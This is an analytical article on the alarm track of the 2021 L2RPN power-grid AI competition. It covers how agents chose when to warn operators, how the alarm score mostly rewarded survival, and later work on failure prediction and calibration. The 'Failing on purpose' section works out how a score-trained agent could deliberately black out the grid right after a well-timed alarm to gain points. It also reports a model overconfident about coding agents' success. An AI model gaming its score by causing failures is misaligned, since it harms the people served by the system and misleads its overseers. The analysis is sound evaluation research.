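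Marot and colleagues describe each of the top two agents in a paragraph, and *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* adds a few sentences on each of the top three. Neither source describes how IndigoSix, which came fourth, chose its alarms, though the team's code is public.

### Xd_silly: an alarm when the search failed

Xd_silly had four modules. The first used fixed rules to reconnect lines when it could and, once the grid was safe, to return the substations to their standard arrangement, the reference topology. The second looked for switching moves to relieve overloads. If switching wasn't enough, the third, an emergency module, tried redispatch, and if the grid was still about to fail, it simulated disconnecting a line to see whether that would help. The fourth module raised the alarms.

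Those alarms depended on the search for switching moves, which worked roughly like this:

1. A neural network estimated how each action would change the margin on every line, meaning the gap between its flow and its limit.
2. The agent used these estimates to explore sequences of up to four actions, one per step, so it could plan 20 minutes ahead.
3. It ran the most promising sequences through the simulator.
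4. If a sequence relieved the overload, the agent had no need for an alarm. If none did, it raised one, unless it had already done so within the last three steps.

The agent used the neural network to save time, because 200 possible actions give 1.6 billion sequences of four, far too many to simulate. But the network's estimates can also rule out a sequence that would have worked, and the agent would then raise a needless alarm.

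Skipping a needed alarm is the more dangerous mistake. Marot and colleagues note that the search did not explicitly account for uncertainty over its four steps. If demand rose unexpectedly or an attack came halfway through, the agent could have skipped an alarm based on a plan that no longer worked.

The search probably helps explain why Xd_silly raised fewer alarms than SupremaciaChina. Xd_silly may also have had fewer overloads to warn about, since it was better at running the grid. The minimum gap between alarms can't be the reason, because Xd_silly's gap was three steps and SupremaciaChina's was five.

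The time between an alarm and a blackout, often three to seven steps, depends at least as much on how long the grid keeps running after the alarm as on how far ahead the agent plans. An agent that can't remove an overload may still be able to move it to another line, which then has its own time limit. The organisers suggest that the interval might reflect how far ahead the agents planned, but two agents' results don't fit this well. Xd_silly planned at most four steps ahead but raised a perfectly timed alarm seven steps before its June blackout. SupremaciaChina made no multi-step plans and still had valid alarms three and four steps ahead.

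The descriptions leave unclear two details that matter for the results: whether Xd_silly tried redispatch before or after it raised an alarm, and how either of the top two agents chose a zone. The second gap is unfortunate because only one of those two agents' nine valid alarms earned full credit for location.

### SupremaciaChina: rules and a learned rating

SupremaciaChina ran the grid greedily, always choosing the action that looked best immediately. When the grid was in danger, it simulated every action on a fixed list and picked the one that left the most heavily loaded line with the lowest load. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* reports that the list had 208 actions and came from the runner-up on the 2020 robustness track, while Marot and colleagues say the actions came from the 2020 winner. The leaderboard shows that the agent took 2.7 times as long to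 run as Xd_silly, possibly because it simulated the whole list.

Its alarm rules checked whether any line was overloaded and whether any was out of service, and they left at least five steps between alarms. The organisers don't specify whether one of the two conditions was enough to raise an alarm. They describe the agent as reacting quickly to any overload and therefore using up its budget quickly.

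If an overload persists, the agent can use its full budget of three alarms within 50 minutes by raising one every five steps. Those alarms are valid for a blackout between 15 and 105 minutes after the first one, so a blackout later in a long attack would have no valid warning.

For about 326 hours of the test, SupremaciaChina had too little budget to raise an alarm. Each shortage lasts at most 16 hours, so the agent must have run short at least about 20 times. By the same calculation, Xd_silly ran short at least about three times.

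The neural network supplemented these rules by rating, as a percentage, how appropriate an alarm would be at that moment. The agent could raise one when the rating was above 70%. The organisers found the rules and the network complementary, and report that adding the network improved the alarm score by a few points on validation scenarios.

That gain is small, since a valid alarm before one more blackout would raise the alarm score over 24 weeks by at least nine points. If the validation set was as large as the final test, better timing or a better choice of zone could explain the whole improvement, even if the agent predicted no additional blackouts. The organisers also don't explain whether the network could veto an alarm the rules called for, or only add alarms of its own. A veto would save budget, while extra alarms would use it up faster.

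Of the top two teams, Xd_silly used machine learning to choose actions and a simple rule to raise alarms, while SupremaciaChina used hand-written rules to choose actions and learned part of its alarm method. SupremaciaChina scored lower, but this is weak evidence against learned alarms because its method for running the grid was also weaker.

### maze-rl: warnings from a tree search

maze-rl adapted AlphaZero, a method that DeepMind developed for board games such as Go and chess. It builds a tree of possible moves and the situations they lead to, with a neural network to guide it towards the promising branches. The search has to look into the future anyway, so it can also help to identify critical situations early, and *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* reports that the team used this for its alarms.

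The survey doesn't explain what counted as critical. The agent might have raised an alarm when most branches ended in a blackout, when even the best branch left a line overloaded, or when some overall estimate of the grid's prospects fell too low. The first rule would cause many needless alarms, because the agent needs only one good branch to survive.

It is also unclear how early the agent's warnings came. In the team's 2021 code, the agent left the grid alone until a line reached 98% of its limit. enliteAI's *Maze-RL L2RPN*, a guide to the 2022 successor from the company behind the team, describes an assistant that starts its tree search once the grid is in a "non-safe" state. If the 2021 agent also waited for its threshold before searching, its warnings could have started only slightly before an overload.

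maze-rl's alarm score was 1.6 points below SupremaciaChina's, so the tree search brought no obvious advantage. But survived weeks also raise the alarm score, and the organisers did not publish week-by-week results for maze-rl. It could have been better at warning and worse at surviving, or the reverse.

### A January week with both outcomes

The organisers' account of one test week, jan28_1, gives an example of how the top two methods could work in practice. Near the start of the week, SupremaciaChina raised two alarms and Xd_silly raised one. Both agents often raised alarms during attacks, but also raised some at other times.

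SupremaciaChina blacked out at step 790, in the early evening of 6 January, the third day. If the week began at midnight, it raised its last alarm at 4:35 p.m. and blacked out at 5:50 p.m. Between those times, it had too little budget for another alarm and made a long run of switching moves that took the grid far from its reference topology. A label on Marot's slide for this week, "6 substations changed", probably refers to this run. To the organisers, the agent's moves no longer seemed to have a purpose or direction. They saw this as typical of a greedy method, which picks the best move available at each step even if it leaves worse choices for the next.

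SupremaciaChina's own rules allowed it to raise another alarm five steps after its last one. That alarm would have come ten steps before the blackout and earned at least 42.7 points, instead of the −200 the agent received. The conditions for it were probably met, because the agent made switching moves like these only when it judged the grid to be in danger. It had most likely recognised the danger but had already used up the budget it needed for another alarm.

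Xd_silly got through that evening with a sequence of four actions, which the organisers called "somehow smart". Its search could plan at most four actions, so it may have found the whole solution at once. In that case its rule would not have triggered an alarm, though the organisers don't report whether it raised one. The comparison may be a little unfair to SupremaciaChina, because the agents may have lost different lines and their grids had probably diverged after more than two days of different moves.

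Xd_silly kept the grid running until step 1,997, at about 10:25 p.m. on the last day. It had saved enough budget to raise a valid alarm 20 minutes before the blackout. The organisers considered this good behaviour towards a human operator, who would have had time to take over. But the alarm came 15 minutes later than their ideal and earned only reduced credit for the zone it indicated, so the operator might have started by looking in the wrong part of the grid.

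### Two weeks with well-timed last alarms

The organisers attributed the well-timed last alarms in dec12_2 and jan28_2 partly to luck, and the agents' methods support that view. Neither published method estimates the time to failure, and both let an agent keep repeating its alarm while the trouble lasts and the budget permits.

In dec12_2, for example, both agents raised their last alarm at step 701. The minimum gaps would have allowed Xd_silly to raise two more before the blackout and SupremaciaChina one more. With enough budget, they would probably have kept sending the operator alarms until the blackout, and the one about 35 minutes before it would not have stood out as a forecast.

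SupremaciaChina failed in jan28_1 in much the same way, but with worse luck. It again ran out of budget during an emergency, and the grid lasted 75 minutes after the agent's last alarm, compared with 40 and 45 minutes in the other two weeks. Because the agent kept the grid running longer, an alarm that would otherwise have been valid no longer counted, and the agent was penalized.

### What the alarms measured

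In three of the seven weeks in which both agents failed, their best alarms came at the same step (20 in the February week, 64 in dec12_1 and 701 in dec12_2). Xd_silly's planning made no difference to the timing of those alarms. The most likely explanation is that an attack or a rise in load caused an overload that both agents could detect, and Xd_silly's search did not immediately find a remedy.

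An overload or a failed search is useful evidence of danger, but it doesn't give the probability of a blackout. Probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the event happens, so a blackout should follow about 70% of the warnings that put the chance at 70%. Nobody has published such a check for any of the 2021 agents. As the organisers describe it, Xd_silly's search gave the alarm module only a yes or no, depending on whether any sequence relieved the overload. After a "no", the grid might be minutes from collapse, or it might lose one line and keep running.

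SupremaciaChina's 70% was a rating of how appropriate an alarm would be, although it looks more like a probability. The organisers don't explain what the team trained the network to predict. If the rating was a calibrated probability that a blackout would follow within the scoring window, at least 70% of the alarms the network triggered should have been valid. By the earlier estimate, only about 4% of all the agent's alarms earned points before a blackout, so either the network triggered very few of them or the percentage meant something different.

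Even with a calibrated probability, an agent would still have to decide what level of risk justified using part of its budget. A small risk can justify an alarm when the budget is full, but an agent with only one alarm left at the start of a long attack should usually wait for stronger evidence. The published descriptions of the top two agents include only fixed limits (gaps of three and five steps, and the 70% threshold) and no adjustment for the remaining budget. If there was no such adjustment, SupremaciaChina would have applied the same standard however many alarms it had left.

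## Why are a capable agent's failures harder to predict?

A capable agent fixes most of the problems that are easy to recognise, so the ones it can't fix tend to give less warning. Marot and colleagues found signs of this while investigating whether hand-written rules had limited the 2021 alarms. The same simple rules predicted more of the blackouts when the grid's controller did nothing than when it searched for remedies.

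### Two controllers and two alarm rules

For this experiment, the organisers split each agent into a controller, which runs the grid, and an alarm module, which decides when to warn. They used two controllers, one that never acted and a "simulation-intensive expert" that used simulation to look for remedies. They paired each controller with two alarm modules and ran all four combinations on the same 24 scenarios, each lasting a month instead of the week used in the final test. Every run ended in a blackout before the month was over.

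The simpler module used what could be called an overload rule, which resembles SupremaciaChina's rules in the competition:

1. Check whether any line is out of service, because of an attack or for maintenance.
2. If so, check whether any line is overloaded.
3. If so, raise an alarm for the zones with overloads.

The other module kept the overload rule and also simulated the loss of each line the opponent could attack. If a loss would push any line's load above a set threshold, the module raised an alarm for the zones where the simulation showed overloads, unless it had already raised one recently. It could therefore warn while every line was still in service and within its limits.

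| Blackouts with a valid alarm, out of 24 | Overload rule | With look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing controller | 14 (58%) | 21 (88%) |
| Searching controller | 10 (42%) | 13 (54%) |

The do-nothing controller with look-ahead raised a valid alarm before a larger share of its blackouts than the competition's winner did. The winner's share was 63%, measured on a different set of scenarios.

With only 24 scenarios, the gap between 14 and 10 could easily be chance. Even if the do-nothing controller had a valid alarm in every scenario where the searching controller had one, two equally predictable controllers would show a gap at least this large 12.5% of the time, according to an exact test. The gap between 21 and 13 is stronger evidence, with a probability between about 1% and 6%, depending on how many scenarios had valid alarms from both controllers. The three extra alarms that the searching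 controller gained with look-ahead could also be chance.

### What a better controller leaves behind

Marot and colleagues explain the gap partly by what happens after an alarm. If one line is out, another is overloaded and the controller does nothing, a blackout is almost inevitable, so the overload rule's alarm is justified. The searching controller relieves some of these overloads, but the rule doesn't factor in the controller's next move, so it raises the alarm anyway and wastes part of the attention budget. There may be no budget left when the controller meets a problem it can't solve.

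If the searching controller relieves nine out of ten such overloads, the rule would warn, on average, of nine overloads that were relieved for each one that ended in a blackout. The budget could still cover one alarm for every attack. But the overload rule, as the organisers published it, sets no minimum gap between alarms. An overload that lasted three steps could use up a full budget, and a day later the agent would have enough for only one more alarm. Some of the searching controller's disadvantage may therefore come from a crude rule, and an agent that first waited to see whether its search succeeded, as Xd_silly did, would waste less of its budget.

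The do-nothing controller may also have failed sooner, before it had used much of its budget. The organisers don't report how long either controller lasted.

They also suggest that the two controllers fail for different reasons. The do-nothing controller may fail in simple ways that a rule can detect, while the searching controller survives those situations and fails later in more complicated ones. They give no breakdown of the failures to support this, but *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues, 2024) provides one for a larger grid from the 2022 L2RPN competition.

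Lehna and colleagues compared an agent that did nothing with two that rearranged substations when lines came close to their limits. The simpler one, Senior, looked for a helpful move once a line reached 95% of its limit. TopoAgent, which extends Senior, also looked for better overall arrangements once a line reached 85%. Each agent attempted 1,662 week-long scenarios ten times. The do-nothing agent failed in 99% of its runs, Senior in 70% and TopoAgent in 69%, for a total of 39,635 failures.

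The researchers used a clustering algorithm to sort the failures into five groups, mainly by the state of the grid one step before the blackout. Two of the groups contained over two thirds of the failures.

| | Many lines disconnected | Many substations rearranged |
|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing agent's failures | 9,225 (56%) | 1,573 (10%) |
| Senior's failures | 1,360 (12%) | 7,191 (61%) |
| TopoAgent's failures | 1,424 (12%) | 6,676 (58%) |
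| Lines out one step before the blackout, average | 3.93 | 0.79 |
| Load on the most heavily loaded line, average | 143% of limit | 103% of limit |

Senior and TopoAgent had about 85% fewer failures than the do-nothing agent in the group with many lines out and severe overloads. Most of their failures were in the other group, where the grid looked much healthier five minutes before it failed. An average of 0.79 lines were out in that group, so every line was in service in at least a fifth of its failures. The overload rule would not have raised an alarm at that moment.

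The grouping partly reflects how the agents work, since an agent that rearranges substations is more likely to have them rearranged when it fails. Still, the weaker signs of danger support the organisers' explanation. A rule based on missing lines and overloads fits the do-nothing agent's typical failure much better than a more capable agent's.

### Attacks that leave no time for a warning

The organisers found two main reasons why some blackouts had no valid alarm. Either the agent had too little budget left, or the grid collapsed so soon after an attack that the alarm came too late to count.

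An agent may be unable to warn the operator of a foreseeable failure because it has used up its alarm budget on needless alarms. Before a sudden attack, though, there may be no sign of danger.

The 2021 rules required an alarm at least 15 minutes before the blackout. If an attack brings down the grid in ten minutes, a valid alarm has to come before the attack. But attacks come at random times, about once a day, so the chance that one will start in any given hour is around 4%. If only one of the ten lines that can be attacked would cause a blackout when lost, the chance of an attack on that line in a given hour is about 0.4% on average.

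Even an agent with a perfect model of the grid would face this limit. It could correctly calculate that losing a certain line would cause a blackout, but if it predicted that the blackout would happen within the hour, it would be wrong at least 96% of the time.

The look-ahead rule works around the problem by warning when the grid is vulnerable, whether or not an attack is coming. This can succeed if the vulnerable periods are short, because a full alarm budget covers little more than two hours. That might be enough for a dangerous evening peak but not for a grid that stays vulnerable all day. No attack would follow most of these alarms, so the operator would see many false alarms even if the agent had assessed the grid correctly every time.

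This limit may explain the six alarms in the 2021 final that came only two steps before a blackout, often right after an attack. If none of those six blackouts could have been foreseen, Xd_silly's five valid alarms in eight failures were the most it could have achieved without luck, and SupremaciaChina missed only one blackout that it could have predicted. That is the most generous reading, since the organisers say only that these alarms often came right after an attack, and some grids may already have been visibly vulnerable before it.

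How suddenly a grid fails also depends on the agent. In one November week (nov34_1), SupremaciaChina's grid blacked out at step 1,267, two steps after its alarm. Xd_silly kept its grid running 75 minutes longer and raised a valid alarm at step 1,274. The agents faced attacks at the same times, though not necessarily on the same lines. A more capable agent's failures may therefore be less obvious, but it may sometimes have more time to warn of them.

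In an extreme case that Lehna and colleagues found on the 2022 grid, an attack on the line between substations 21 and 22 always caused a blackout, because the remaining lines could not carry enough power to the nearby demand and the agents had no way to reduce that demand. The cascade took fewer than three steps. This attack caused 4,057 of the failures, or about 10%, and the researchers consider it a design error in the environment. An agent that waited for the attack could never have given a valid alarm under the 2021 rules. But a warning that the grid could not survive losing that line would always have been correct, and the 2023 competition's alert was this kind of warning.

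### Have learned predictors done better than rules?

The organisers concluded that rule-based alarms were not enough for a complex controller and that a learned alarm module could probably do better. Their only direct evidence was the small gain from SupremaciaChina's neural network. Researchers have since trained more ambitious predictors, but the main published results include no comparison with a simple alarm rule on the same agent, so it is still unclear whether learning helps, and by how much.

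Lehna and colleagues trained five types of model to classify the state of the grid as safe or as one, three or five steps from a blackout. The best was LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees. It chose the right class 82% of the time and correctly distinguished safe states from approaching failures 87% of the time. The second figure was the same on a separate set of scenarios from the 2022 competition's validation data.

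These figures are less impressive as a test of early warning. One of the three failure classes covered states a single step before the blackout, when an alarm would have been too late to count in the 2021 competition. Five steps ahead, when a warning would be more useful, the model's average predicted probability of survival was still 38%. The researchers suggest that such states are hard to tell from safe ones because a sudden attack can destabilise the grid. They also labelled some states as safe if the blackout was at least six steps away, so a warning seven steps ahead, which the 2021 organisers considered ideal, could count as an error.

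Half of the states in the data were close to a blackout, a far higher share than an operator would see. Suppose only one risky-looking state in 100 leads to a blackout, and the model is right 87% of the time about both safe and failing states. It would flag about 14 of every 100 such states, and only about 6% of its warnings would be followed by a blackout. The real figure could be better or worse, but accuracy on a balanced dataset can't show how many needless alarms an operator would receive.

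The model may also have learned something close to the overload rule. Of its 30 most important inputs, 16 measured how long a particular line had been overloaded. It had other useful information, including the time of day and which agent was running the grid, but Lehna and colleagues don't report how much this improved its predictions compared with using overloads alone. They also don't give its accuracy for each agent, which would have directly tested whether the more capable agents' failures were harder to predict.

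AI4REALNET, a research project funded by the European Union, has continued this work. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's official report for the year to September 2025, attributes better failure prediction to graph neural networks, which take the grid's layout as part of their input, but gives no figures. Bessa's *AINETUS* (2026), a presentation of the project's open-source assistant for operators, lists failure prediction as one of the assistant's "alarm functions".

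One part of that assistant works on the same grid as the 2021 competition. AINETUS's *Forecast RL Agent Failure* describes a program that predicts whether an agent would fail if the grid lost a particular line. The program forecasts demand and production an hour ahead, simulates the loss of the line and trains a classifier on the outcomes. This method resembles the organisers' look-ahead rule but adds two estimates of uncertainty.

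The first estimate covers uncertainty in the forecast itself, such as how much wind production might differ from the expected value. The second covers how unfamiliar the current state of the grid is. To measure this, the developers train a neural network to imitate the agent and to report how much evidence it has for each possible action. The uncertainty is

*u* = *K* / (*α*₁ + … + *α*ₖ)

where *K* is the number of actions and each *α* is 1 plus the evidence for one action. With 200 actions and no evidence, the sum is 200 and *u* is 1. If evidence raises the sum to 800, *u* falls to 0.25. The number describes the imitator, so it is useful only if the imitator finds the same situations unfamiliar as the agent does.

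The developers then use two language models to turn the classifier's results into readable rules. One model writes a rule for each power line, and the other checks it for false alarms and missed failures. One rule predicts failure after the loss of a certain line if the most heavily loaded line is already at 82% of its limit, or if forecasts and uncertainty together indicate a problem. Rules like this can warn of a failure before any overload, and an operator can check them. The English wording can differ from the code, though. In another rule, the code requires the second type of uncertainty to be at least 0.79, but the English sentence has "at most 0.79". AINETUS provides no accuracy figures for either the classifier or the rules.

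Better error estimates could also make simulations of line outages more reliable. *Trustworthiness Layer for Foundation Models in Power Systems* (Alcántara and Chatzivasileiadis, 2026) adds statistical confidence bounds to GridFM, a general-purpose AI model of power grids, for assessing the loss of several grid elements at once. The method is deliberately cautious, to miss as few dangerous cases as possible. Designers of an alarm module with a limited budget would have to weigh that caution against the extra false alarms.

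The clearest figures on this trade-off come from Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*. Zhang studied local distribution grids rather than high-voltage transmission. A learned controller handed over to a slower, more conservative program when its uncertainty was too high. Zhang measured uncertainty by how much several learned estimates of an action's long-term results differed.

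This disagreement predicted moderately well how badly the controller would do. Its rank correlation with the controller's lost reward was 0.61, where 1 is a perfect ranking, and its correlation with extra violations of grid limits was 0.46. Standard methods for detecting unusual data were almost as good as the disagreement at recognising unfamiliar conditions, but their correlations with lost reward were slightly negative and their correlations with extra violations were close to zero. A controller can cope well in unfamiliar conditions, so detecting them is a poor way to predict failure.

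Zhang set the handover threshold on separate examples of serious failure. With a threshold that missed about 10% of those failures, the conservative program took over in 75.8% of the test episodes and removed 94.0% of the excess cost from violations. With a threshold that missed about 20%, the program took over in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0% of the excess cost. Zhang's tests concentrated on unusual conditions such as demand surges and falsified sensor readings, so handovers might be rarer in normal operation. A human operator in the backup program's place would have to step in during most of the test episodes even at the less cautious setting and, unlike the program, would get tired.

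## Does a high alarm score show that an agent knows its own limits?

An agent could get a high alarm score by warning well before its blackouts or by having few blackouts, and the score alone doesn't show which. Marot and colleagues nonetheless wrote that the 2021 results validated "the framework used for modelling and evaluating trust", because the best agents had both high operational scores and high alarm scores. That pattern would also appear if the alarm score mostly measured skill at running the grid.

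### How much of the score is survival

Each survived week earned 100 points, with or without alarms. Now imagine an agent that never raises an alarm but survives 20 of the 24 weeks. Its alarm score would be:

(20 × 100 − 4 × 200) / 24 = 50

The silent agent's score is well above SupremaciaChina's 31.17 and close to Xd_silly's 51.94. If the agent survived one more week, its score would rise to 62.5, the best in the competition.

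The top two agents score much lower if the weeks they survived are left out. In the scenario table, Xd_silly averages about −34 over its eight blackouts and SupremaciaChina about −77, on a scale from −200 to 100. Each agent also survived 16 weeks, which made its overall alarm score positive.

The do-nothing controller is the opposite case. With the look-ahead alarm module, it had a valid alarm before 21 of 24 blackouts in the organisers' experiment. Suppose that every one of those alarms came at the ideal time but named the wrong zone:

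(21 × 66.7 − 3 × 200) / 24 = 33.3

This agent never survives, so its average over blackouts alone is also 33, far better than either finalist's. Yet its alarm score is lower than that of the agent that never warns. The comparison is only an illustration, because the experiment used month-long scenarios and the organisers didn't publish the timing or zones of the agent's alarms.

The leaderboard shows the same dependence on survival. Across the five teams the organisers list, the correlation between operational and alarm scores is above 0.99. Five teams are too few to be conclusive, and a strong team may well be good at both tasks, but the scores give almost no evidence of a separate skill at warning.

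### Is survival the right priority?

The organisers gave survival full marks because "avoiding failure should always be favored". Research on selective classification, in which a program can decline to answer when its confidence is low, supports ranking assistants this way. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, define the goal as preventing silent failures, which are errors that the program doesn't flag. A program can do that by making fewer errors or by flagging more of them, so they argue that an overall measure should reward both.

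They contrast this with the failure version of AUROC, which measures flagging alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen error, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The number of errors doesn't affect it, which makes it unsuitable for choosing the best overall system but much closer to a measure of self-knowledge.

If every valid alarm earned full marks, the alarm score would be 100 minus 300 times the share of all weeks that ended in a silent failure. The imaginary silent agent and SupremaciaChina both failed silently in four weeks out of 24, and the do-nothing controller and Xd_silly both did so in three, though the agents in each pair reached the same figure in very different ways.

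A less accurate AI can be the more helpful assistant if its confidence ratings better distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, model a person who sees an AI's answer and confidence rating, then follows either that answer or their own, whichever is more likely to be right. If the person is right 70% of the time, the model predicts that an AI with 75% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.60 would raise the pair's accuracy to about 76%. An AI with 70% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.85 would raise it to about 81%. In an experiment, 110 people judged which colour of dot was most common in an animation, and more informative confidence ratings led to better decisions.

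The advantage disappears if the person can only guess, because the best policy is then to follow the AI every time. On the grid, the advantage depends on whether the operator can act on an alarm. Xd_silly had eight blackouts, five of them with valid alarms, and the silent agent would have four. An operator would have fewer blackouts with Xd_silly only by preventing more than 80% of the ones it warned about.

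### Failing on purpose

A perfect alarm before a blackout earned as many alarm points as survival, so an agent could raise an alarm and then let the grid fail 35 minutes later. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) studied this kind of problem in prediction markets. For example, an in-house market on whether a product will be released may give employees a reason to sabotage the product. Most theory on scoring forecasts assumes that forecasts don't affect the outcome, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out, but a grid controller affects the outcome at every step.

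An agent that would otherwise survive the week gains nothing from this trick, because it would get 100 alarm points either way and would lose operational points. But an agent that expects to black out without a valid alarm could raise its alarm score from −200 to 100, which adds 90 points to the week's total.

RTE's *Source code for grid2op.utils.l2rpn_2020_scores* calculates the cost of a blackout as if all demand for the rest of the week went unmet, at the price of the most expensive generator, so earlier blackouts cost more. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) describes the scoring scale as −100 for an initial failure, 0 for the do-nothing agent's result and 80 for completing all the scenarios. If demand is steady, an agent's score therefore rises linearly with how long it survives, from 0 at the step where the do-nothing agent fails to about 80 at the end of the week.

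If the do-nothing agent fails after two days, the remaining five days are worth 80 operational points, or 56 points of the total score, which is about 11 points a day. An agent that was certain to black out later without a valid alarm would score higher by deliberately failing with a valid alarm at any time in those five days, because the alarm would gain it 90 points and failing early would lose it at most 56.

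Failing deliberately would lose points in ordinary conditions. Xd_silly had three blackouts without valid alarms in about 132 days, or a 2.3% chance per day. If it failed on purpose a day before the end of the week, it would avoid an expected loss of about two points but give up 11. The daily risk would have to be more than five times the average for deliberate failure to raise the expected score.

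In the January week jan28_1, the agent SupremaciaChina raised its last alarm at step 775, ran out of alarm budget and blacked out at step 790. If it had let the grid fail at step 782, the alarm would have been perfectly timed and earned at least 66.7 points instead of −200. This would have added at least 80 points to the week's total, while losing eight steps (40 minutes) of operation would have subtracted less than one. The agent's average score over the 24 weeks would have risen by more than three points.

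The agent would also have had to fail by overloading a line, because RTE's public alarm class gives no credit for alarms before other kinds of blackout. It could cause the overload by switching, and choose a line in the zone its alarm had named.

The organisers found no deliberate failures by the two best agents, but that is weak evidence about an agent trained by trial and error on the score itself. Such an agent could learn to fail deliberately without its developers intending it.

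### Counting the alarms

The share of blackouts an agent warns about means little unless we also know how many alarms it raises. Suppose two teams attach different alarm modules to the same controller, which survives 16 of 24 weeks and blacks out in the other eight. Each module raises a perfect alarm before six of the eight blackouts, but one raises 12 alarms in all and the other 120. The attention budget would allow either total.

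| | Selective module | Frequent module |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm score | 75 | 75 |
| Blackouts with a valid alarm | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Alarms raised | 12 | 120 |
| Share of alarms that were valid | 50% | 5% |
| Blackouts with a valid alarm if limited to 12 alarms | 6 | 0.6 on average |

The last row is based on the assumption that the frequent module can't rank its alarms by quality, so a limit of 12 leaves a random tenth of them. At the same alarm rate, the selective module warns of ten times as many blackouts. The alarm score doesn't reflect this difference because it doesn't directly penalize false alarms.

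Researchers who predict epileptic seizures face a similar problem, because seizures are rare and patients can tolerate only a limited number of warnings. *Comparison between epileptic seizure prediction and forecasting based on machine learning* reports the share of seizures predicted together with the number of false alarms per hour. The hourly rate excludes the time after each false alarm when the model can't raise another. The same adjustment matters for SupremaciaChina, which spent 10% of the time without enough budget to raise an alarm. Excluding that time raises its estimated rate from 0.75 to 0.83 false alarms a day, compared with 0.60 for Xd_silly.

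The seizure researchers also test whether a model does better than chance. They move each seizure to a random time in the seizure-free part of the recording and count how many of the moved seizures the same alarms would have predicted. A fairer test for the grid would move blackouts only to other times during attacks, so that an agent couldn't pass just by noticing that a line is disconnected.

A comparison at a single alarm rate can still favour one module by luck. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a study of robot controllers, averages the share of failures caught in time over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%, where a false alarm is any alarm during a successful run. That definition would be too coarse for week-long grid scenarios, since Xd_silly averaged more than four alarms a week and probably had few weeks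 without one. Averaging over a range of alarms per day would work better.

Two other robotics papers show how timing can distort the results. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) gives a correct warning more credit the earlier it comes. A warning a quarter of the way through a failed run counts as correct for the remaining 75% of the run. This makes sense for a short robot task, but under the same rule on the grid, an alarm on Monday would earn more credit than one on Friday for a blackout on Friday night. The 2021 competition avoided this problem with its time window.

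*EgoOddball* (2026) warns that a monitor can get credit because some runs last longer than others. In earlier robot research that it cites, a simple counter separated failed from successful runs perfectly. Another monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when the comparison used only the early part of each run. *EgoOddball* recommends judging all runs over a common observation window. In grid scenarios the imbalance is reversed, because failed runs are shorter. Xd_silly's failed runs lasted two and a half days on average, which left less time for false alarms than the full weeks it survived.

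### Do the probabilities match what happens?

The 2021 rules didn't require agents to give probabilities with their alarms. If they had, the organisers could have checked the agents' calibration, for example whether a blackout followed about 30% of the alarms raised at 30% confidence. Measuring the true share to within ten percentage points would take about 80 alarms at that level, about as many as Xd_silly raised in the entire final test.

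The Brier score gives forecasters a reason to report such probabilities honestly. It is the squared difference between the stated probability *c* and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is *p*, the expected penalty is:

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)²

The first term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the best forecast is the true probability. But the rule would not prevent deliberate failure. A controller facing a 30% risk has an expected penalty of 0.21 if it reports that risk. If it forecast a blackout with certainty and then caused one, its penalty would be zero.

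Calibration alone is also not enough. In the final test, about 0.25% of Xd_silly's steps fell within the hour before a blackout. An agent that reported a risk of 0.25% at every step would be well calibrated but useless to an operator. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the reverse example of someone who is 100% confident in every right answer and 99% confident in every wrong one. These ratings separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly but are badly calibrated.

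Better calibration can therefore be mistaken for better self-knowledge. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to estimate whether coding agents built on the same models had succeeded. When GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed finished work, it estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but only 35% of the attempts had succeeded. Telling it to look for bugs improved its calibration, but its estimates fell almost as much for successful work (11 points) as for failed work (12 points), so it was no better at telling them apart. The researchers got much better calibration by rescaling the original estimates.

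An alarm module can also raise its score simply by warning more often. The organisers didn't report how many alarms their look-ahead module raised, so some of its gain over the overload rule may have come from warning more often.

An agent can achieve even a good AUROC without foresight. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, lists three reasons an agent's confidence might match its results: the task is easy, the attempt is almost over, or the agent can tell that this attempt is going well. Only the last is foresight about the attempt itself. Hathidara trained a small language model to report its chance of success at each step of tasks such as text-based games and online shopping. The AUROC of these reports rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85 in three environments, but a predictor using only the step number and the length of the model's output did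 at least as well in two of them.

After further training in one of the game environments, the agent could recognise from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail. But comparing attempts at the same task showed that it had more trouble telling a successful attempt from a failed one.

This distinction matters for the grid because the finalists each failed eight weeks, and seven of those weeks were the same. An alarm module might simply recognise difficult weeks. To test whether it does more, researchers could run the same week many times with different attacks, then compare the surviving and failing runs at the same step. Lehna and colleagues ran each scenario ten times per agent, so their data may already allow this comparison, but their published accuracy figures pool all the scenarios.

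### Testing alarms on the same controller

Comparing two complete agents can't separate the quality of their alarms from their skill at running the grid. Psychologists have a related problem when they measure how well people judge their own answers. Servajean and Servajean explain that people who are better at a task also have more information for judging whether their answers are right, so they may appear more self-aware. A measure called meta-*d*′ corrects for this by estimating the level of skill an ideal observer would need to produce the same confidence ratings. Dividing meta-*d*′ by the person's actual skill, *d*′, shows how much of the available information the person's ratings reflect. A ratio of 1 is normally the optimum.

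In one test, AI models had to detect whether a sentence was missing a "the". GPT-5's *d*′ was more than twice that of either of the other two models, but the differences in the corrected ratio were too small to be conclusive. The correction works for tasks with two possible answers, so it can't be applied directly to a week of grid control. The direction of the problem may also differ, because in the organisers' experiment the less capable controller's failures were more predictable.

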